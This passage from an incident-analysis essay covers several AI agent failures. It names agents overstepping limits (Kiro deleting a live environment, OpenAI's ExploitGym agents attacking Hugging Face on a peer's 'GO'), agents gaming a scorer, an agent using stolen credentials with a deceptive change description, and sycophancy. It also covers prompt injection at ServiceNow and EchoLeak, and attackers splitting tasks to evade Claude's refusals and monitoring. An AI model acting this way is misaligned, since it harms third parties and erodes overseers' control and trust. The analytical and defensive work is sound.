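Several cases support the sceptic. A single ServiceNow agent that could read strangers' tickets and update records would also be vulnerable to Costello's instruction. Hardy's compiler was one program, Google's flaw was in one server, and Willison explained the Instagram takeovers with one chatbot. Dividing the work can even help, as it did when Lupinacci and colleagues gave the second agent a tool that needed only an address. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian government's summary of the Gradient report, published by the Department of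 Industry, Science and Resources, concedes that none of the failures it covers is entirely new, though agents make them happen faster and on a larger scale.

The CaMeL experiment is the best evidence on the other side. A single CaMeL agent with all the tools would have written its whole plan before opening the database, so the planted text could not have added a step. Three agents with the same protection sent the data out, so in that case dividing the work removed the protection. Other cases don't allow merging the agents, because Alice and Bob are different people and the two assistants in Unit 42's demonstration had different owners.

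Dividing a task can also hide what it is for. Will Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that used Claude for espionage in 2025. The group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces and gave these to other copies of Claude. This got past the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. A single agent that saw the whole job would have had more reason to refuse.

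Groups of agents can also go wrong without an attacker. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes an experiment in which one agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that a real list had existed and become corrupted, and they all tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

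Will Anderson, who works for a foundation devoted to cooperation among AI systems, thinks that groups can make individual misbehaviour worse. He cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test and shared methods on a hidden message board. Some agents justified continuing by saying that their peers were doing it. But OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test and used models with weakened refusals, and an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Anderson also cites a contrary result from Anthropic, in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working separately when both processed the same amount of text.

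Excessive authority accounts for most of the harm in the table, so reducing it is the best place to start. But the sceptic wrongly assumes that people can see how much authority an agent has. A merged ServiceNow agent would have looked dangerous to any reviewer, whereas the categorising agent looked harmless.

### Less control at each boundary

Only someone who controls the agents can merge them or reduce their authority. Reid and colleagues therefore sort multi-agent systems by how much governance the agents share, and identify who can act on each risk.

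- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent and can inspect, restrict or remove any of them.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. Each controls only its own agents, and their interests may conflict.
- **Open environments:** agents deal with unknown counterparties, and no central authority sets rules.

A company that controls every agent can require "structured handoffs", in which agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In Reid and colleagues' example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had sent a form, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would have been blank,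 and the booking agent would have asked for those details.

Forms prevent the receiving agent from filling gaps with false assumptions and leave less room for a stranger's instructions, but they don't make the contents true. A field for a supplier's bank account could hold a fraudster's number as easily as a paragraph could.

A company can't impose such a form on other organisations by itself. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources compares federated governance to air travel, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore is routine because both countries follow a shared framework. For agents, a shared framework would mean common conditions of entry, shared identity systems and monitoring that covers everyone's agents. Without that monitoring, it may be that no participant sees enough to notice, for example, that two companies' pricing agents have learned to match each other's increases.

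In an open environment, a company can either restrict its agent to a few safe actions or let it deal only with agents that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards. The second option depends on registers and reputation systems, which are not yet widely established and which attackers can manipulate, for instance by registering many false identities that vouch for one another.

The tiers describe who could act, but not whether they will. Reid and colleagues list ServiceNow's orchestrator as an example of singular governance, yet according to Costello, many ServiceNow customers didn't know there was anything to change.

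There is also little evidence so far about dealings between organisations. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents even internally, apart from coding tools that start helper agents. Much of what their report covers beyond the singular tier is therefore a forecast. Their warning about customer service also suggests that an organisation can enter a tier without choosing to, although they write that it enters one by choosing to operate there. A company may build an assistant for human customers and believe that it controls every agent involved. If a customer then sends an AI agent instead, the company is dealing with an agent it doesn't govern.

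## How an incident analysis should treat a system that worked as designed

The company has often explained a failure like these before an investigator looks at it. ServiceNow called its agents' behaviour intended, and Meta said its support tool had functioned as intended. Such a statement shows, at most, that the software met its specification. It doesn't show whether the specification was any good, or whether one part relied on another for something nobody had guaranteed. Calling a failure "user error" ends an inquiry in much the same way, by blaming a person instead of the design.

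An outage in December 2025 affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. Bonner (2026), in *AI Agents in Production*, summarises the Financial Times' report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a customer-facing system without a second person's approval. Kiro decided the best repair was to delete and rebuild the environment, and the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The Decoder reports that Amazon also said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

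All of this may be true, but Amazon also made peer review mandatory for access to live production systems. If one engineer's mistake had been the whole explanation, Amazon could have corrected only that engineer's role. It changed the rules for other people too, which suggests that its review found a weakness in the rules. The public statements don't explain why nobody had noticed that the role was too broad, or whether Kiro asked for authorisation on this occasion.

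Gizmodo grants that a person could have made the same error and replies that a person didn't, but one outage can't show that people are safer. A better objection is that permissions written for engineers rest on the trust assumption that whoever holds them will hesitate before deleting a live system, and nobody had guaranteed that Kiro would.

Meta had an internal incident in March 2026, separate from the Instagram takeovers. The Information reported that an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and that the agent posted an answer there without approval. Bonner writes that when someone followed the advice, sensitive company and user data became visible for about two hours to employees who had no right to see it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It also said that "no user data was mishandled" and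 that a human engineer could have given bad advice too.

Those replies concern what happened to the data and how good the advice was. They don't explain how the answer got onto the forum or what the person who followed it thought it was. That person may have assumed an engineer had checked it. It is also odd that one piece of bad advice could expose so much data, whoever wrote it.

Bonner, who works for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, argues that blaming "user error" can hide a faulty process. If people routinely give agents excessive permissions, correcting one of those people won't prevent the next incident.

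### What the labels are good for

After an outage, a label like "a misconfigured role" helps engineers identify what to repair and helps other teams check for the same problem. Cloud companies and their customers also divide security duties, and knowing whether a system worked as designed helps decide which side has to act. Without that division, a customer who made every employee an administrator could blame the vendor for the result.

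Vulnerability lists also need a limit on what they include. CVE, which lists BodySnatcher, gained about 40,000 entries in 2024, and administrators use it to decide what to patch first. It would be useless for that if it had an entry for every feature that could do harm if misused, including every command that deletes files.

"It worked as designed" can be a valuable finding. If it is correct, investigators can stop looking for a bug and examine the design, but it is a mistake to end the analysis with that finding. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the main goal of incident analysis as preventing future incidents, and considers the analysis of AI incidents still "nascent". A finding that assigns responsibility for the last incident may do nothing to prevent another.

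### Accidents in which no part failed

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, introduced STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in 2004 and developed it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In older models, an accident is a chain of events that begins with a failure, so investigators look for the part that failed. Leveson argues that this approach misses accidents in which every part meets its requirements and the danger comes from how the parts interact.

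One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most probably, the landing legs jolted as they unfolded, and their sensors produced a brief signal that looked like touchdown. The software shut off the engines, as its requirements prescribed on touchdown, while the spacecraft was still about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, but the software requirements didn't properly account for them.

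STAMP treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. It decides what to do next using its process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. The system as a whole has constraints it must never violate. An accident happens when the controllers fail to enforce those constraints, often because a controller's process model is wrong.

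In these terms, a trust assumption is a part of a process model that no feedback would correct. For example, ServiceNow's Record Management agent would have received the same request, with the same rights, whether or not the administrator wanted the request made.

Leveson developed STAMP for accidents, in which nobody is trying to cause harm. William Young and Leveson extended it to security in 2014, arguing that analysts should begin with the losses they want to prevent rather than attackers' methods. This approach suits the cases here because the constraint on ServiceNow's agents is the same whether a stranger violates it on purpose or an employee by accident. An attacker can make a violation more likely, though, by creating conditions that would almost never arise by chance.

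### CAST, applied to ServiceNow's agents

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating an accident with this model. Her 2019 handbook divides it into five parts:

1. Assemble the basic information: the system's boundary, the loss, the hazard that led to it, the constraint that should have prevented it, and the events, described without blame.
2. Model the control structure, which means working out who or what was supposed to control what, and with what feedback.
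3. Analyse each controller's contribution, and ask why its actions made sense given what it knew.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, changes over time or commercial pressure.
5. Recommend improvements, assign them to someone, and arrange to find out whether they work.

In the ServiceNow case, the boundary of the analysis has to include the customer's administrator and the people at ServiceNow who chose the defaults. An analyst who examined only the two agents would find that both had worked as designed and would have little left to investigate. The loss would be someone reading a ticket that its access list bars them from reading. Costello ran a demonstration, so no customer lost anything, but CAST also works for near misses. The hazard is that an agent uses one person's authority to do what another person wants. The constraint is therefore that an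 agent may use a person's authority only for what that person has asked for, which the access list doesn't enforce.

The control structure runs roughly as follows, with each controller acting on the next:

ServiceNow's designers → the customer's administrator → the Orchestrator → the agents → the tickets

The designers act through defaults and documentation, and the administrator acts by publishing agents and choosing which tools need approval. Feedback should flow back to them, but some of it was missing. If Costello is right that most administrators had never heard of the Orchestrator, they weren't watching what it did.

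For the third part, the analyst fills in a table like this one.

| Controller | What it did | What it took to be true | Why this made sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorising agent | Followed text in a ticket and sought help | The text was part of its task. | Tickets consist largely of requests. |
| Orchestrator | Brought in an agent that could change tickets | Agents on one team may help one another. | Both agents met its conditions. |
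| Record Management agent | Copied one ticket into another | The request served the administrator. | It was running with the administrator's rights. |
| Administrator | Published both agents to one channel | Publishing settles who can use an agent. | The team formed automatically. |
| ServiceNow's designers | Made published agents discoverable by default | Customers would restrict agents where necessary. | Discovery saves customers work. |

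The last two rows are partly guesswork, and a real investigator would interview the people concerned. An investigator using CAST asks why each action made sense before asking what anyone should have done, because a decision can look foolish to someone who already knows the outcome.

The fourth part reveals problems that don't belong to any single row. ServiceNow relied on customers to configure their agents safely, while customers who left the settings alone relied on ServiceNow to have chosen safe ones. ServiceNow and its customers therefore had the same mismatch between assumption and guarantee as the agents did. The system also changed each time a new agent was published, but nothing prompted anyone to review the existing agents. The handling of Costello's report was another problem. If a company screens reports by asking whether the product departed from its design, it will reject reports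 that the design is unsafe, which are the ones its designers most need.

In CAST terms, ServiceNow's updated documentation corrects some administrators' process models. An analyst might recommend that ServiceNow take two stronger measures. When an administrator publishes an agent, the software could show everything the enlarged team would be able to do. The access check could also consider the rights of whoever wrote the text behind a request, as suggested earlier. ServiceNow could check whether the first measure worked by counting how many customers still had one automatic team six months later.

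CAST produces a long list of contributing factors without ranking them, and two analysts may draw different control structures for the same case. An outsider can complete perhaps half of the analysis, because only ServiceNow knows the reasons behind its defaults. Leveson deliberately avoids blame because people who expect it tend to hide what they know. But a customer who has lost data will reasonably want to know who owes them compensation, and courts and contracts have to settle that separately because a list of causes shared among five controllers doesn't establish liability.

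### The records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a similar approach designed for AI agents, which sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups.

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools.
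- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion, such as an unclear task, a tool with excessive access or a prompt injection in an email.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

System factors can interact even within one model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that its changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have combined to cause the problem.

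The third group, cognitive errors, needs care when there are several agents. The Record Management agent interpreted its request correctly and carried it out, but it had no information that a stranger had written the request. An analyst who records this as a cognitive error will lead developers to build a more capable model, when the scaffolding never passed on the information that any model would need. Ezell and colleagues allow a factor to fit more than one group, and advise choosing the group that best helps to identify a repair. Here the repair would be to the scaffolding.

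Investigators need three kinds of records to find out which factors contributed to an incident. Activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and scaffolding, along with the model's written reasoning. System documentation should identify the exact version and any recent changes. Tool records should show what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and what state the tool was in before and after. If the incident is severe, it may also be justified to let investigators rerun the system.

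EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why analysts need these records. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that the scaffolding had failed to stop the attack, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Those two failures need different fixes.

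Much of this material is private, so Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in the incident report and giving complete ones to investigators who ask. They recommend keeping complete logs for a limited initial period, extended if an investigation requires it, and cite Anthropic's default at the time, which was 30 days. Meta discovered the Instagram breach more than six weeks after it began, so under a 30-day limit some evidence about the takeovers would have been deleted before anyone looked for it.

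Even complete logs have limits, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. When agents work together, someone also has to compare their logs, as with Alice's and Bob's. If the agents belong to different companies, both companies have to keep their records, and the records need a shared identifier that follows a task from one agent to the next.

### Does intended behaviour count as a vulnerability?

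The CVE programme lets the organisations it has authorised to assign entries decide what counts as a vulnerability. These are often the vendors themselves, including ServiceNow. The programme's rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The definition doesn't require the product to have departed from its design. ServiceNow could therefore have treated agent recruitment as a vulnerability, since the access list on the ticket was an explicit policy and the attack violated it. But the rules give vendors a good deal of discretion, and ServiceNow decided not to treat it as one.

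Insecure defaults do get CVE entries. Apache Superset, a program for charting data, shipped with a default secret key, and anyone who knew it could forge a login on systems where administrators hadn't replaced it. This became CVE-2023-27524 even though the installation instructions told administrators to replace the key. CWE, a companion list of weakness types, has separate categories for insecure defaults and confused deputies.

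Design flaws can qualify too, and the key reinstallation attacks on WPA2 received ten entries. Under the programme's counting rules, the number of entries for a flaw in a shared standard depends on whether anyone could implement the standard securely. If a secure implementation is possible, each vulnerable product gets its own entry; otherwise, one entry covers every product. This resembles the test suggested earlier for dividing blame between MCP and its implementers, and it is consistent with the separate entry for Google's toolbox.

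EchoLeak also has an entry, so the programme doesn't exclude prompt injection. Recruitment is harder to list because an entry identifies a product and its affected versions, while the danger at ServiceNow depended on which agents a customer had grouped together. An entry could still have covered the default setting that grouped them.

European law asks about harm instead. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

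- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The reporting duty covers incidents as well as malfunctions, so a provider can't avoid it by showing that the system worked as designed. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two for critical infrastructure.

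The duty applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing. A help-desk agent or an account-recovery assistant would probably fall outside it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. An analyst therefore has to check the amended dates before assuming that the duty covers a particular incident.

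Since August 2025, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A draft of the accompanying code of practice called for a "root cause analysis", but Ezell and colleagues noted at the time that the EU hadn't described how to conduct one. For leaked personal data, the older General Data Protection Regulation may matter more. It generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the authorities of a breach, whether or not AI was involved.

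### Agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody described the attack as intended behaviour. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each had to exploit a particular software weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored.

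The agents exceeded their task, and many of them recognised this. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". An analyst therefore has to explain why agents went past a limit they had recognised.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was going to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, although the other had no authority to give it. The first agent had already worked out what the user had authorised, but it let a peer overrule that. A record of provenance would therefore have helped it much less than it would have helped ServiceNow's Record Management agent, which had no way of knowing whose wishes it was serving.

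Some agents refused to take part. One called the activity "clearly unethical", so the influence of peers was strong but not irresistible.

Anderson writes that OpenAI believes its agents learned to defer to other agents partly because it had trained them as subagents, which carry out tasks for an orchestrator. This is plausible, since an agent rewarded for doing what an orchestrator asks could learn to treat any message from another agent as an assignment. The training would then have worked as designed, but the designers would have assumed that only an orchestrator would send such messages.

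OpenAI's published account attributes only the unauthorised communication to generalisation from multi-agent training. It lists the agents' adoption of one another's goals as a separate pattern, without tracing it to that training. The company is now building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. As in Peigné and colleagues' chemistry laboratory, it will also need to measure how much legitimate work the agents then refuse.

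Wijk and colleagues, from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
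| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

If these figures are roughly right, nearly every agent had something to gain from the attack, so deference was not the main reason for joining. Deference is clearer where several agents risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the group. One of them reasoned, "We should obey collective." Wijk and colleagues also mention an OpenAI researcher's remark that training in collaboration could have explained why agents followed one another's requests. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so no outsider has tested the idea.

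They also describe a false belief behind much of the activity. Early on, the agents had found a way to get the answers, but they thought the scorer would check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. In STAMP's terms, the agents had a wrong process model of the scorer, which led hundreds of them to attack another company.

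The outside investigators were only partly independent of OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, agreed to the seven questions in advance, and could remove non-public information from their report. It didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues disclose all of this and state that they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

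A bigger concern is that the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, do most of the transcript reading. They did this because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that they didn't believe the model had deceived them but couldn't confirm it.

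The investigators caught the first analysis agent being too charitable. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Like the agent that waited for "GO", the reviewer mistook approval from peers for permission.

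### Questions for an analyst

- **What must never happen, and which part had the job of preventing it?** At ServiceNow, no part had the job of checking whose wishes a request expressed.
- **Who drew the boundary around the part that "worked"?** Meta drew it so that the faulty check on email addresses fell outside its support tool.
- **What did each part rely on, and had anyone promised it?** Nobody had promised Bob that Alice would return his nonce only to him.
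- **Could the part that acted have known better?** The Record Management agent couldn't have, so it needed more information. The agent that waited for "GO" already had the information it needed.
- **What changed after the assumption was last true?** For Hardy's compiler, it was the new licence.
- **Would the repair protect the next person in the same position?** Correcting one engineer's role at Amazon would not have, but peer review might.
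- **Does whoever is doing the analysis share the assumption under investigation?** In the Hugging Face case, an AI reviewer did.
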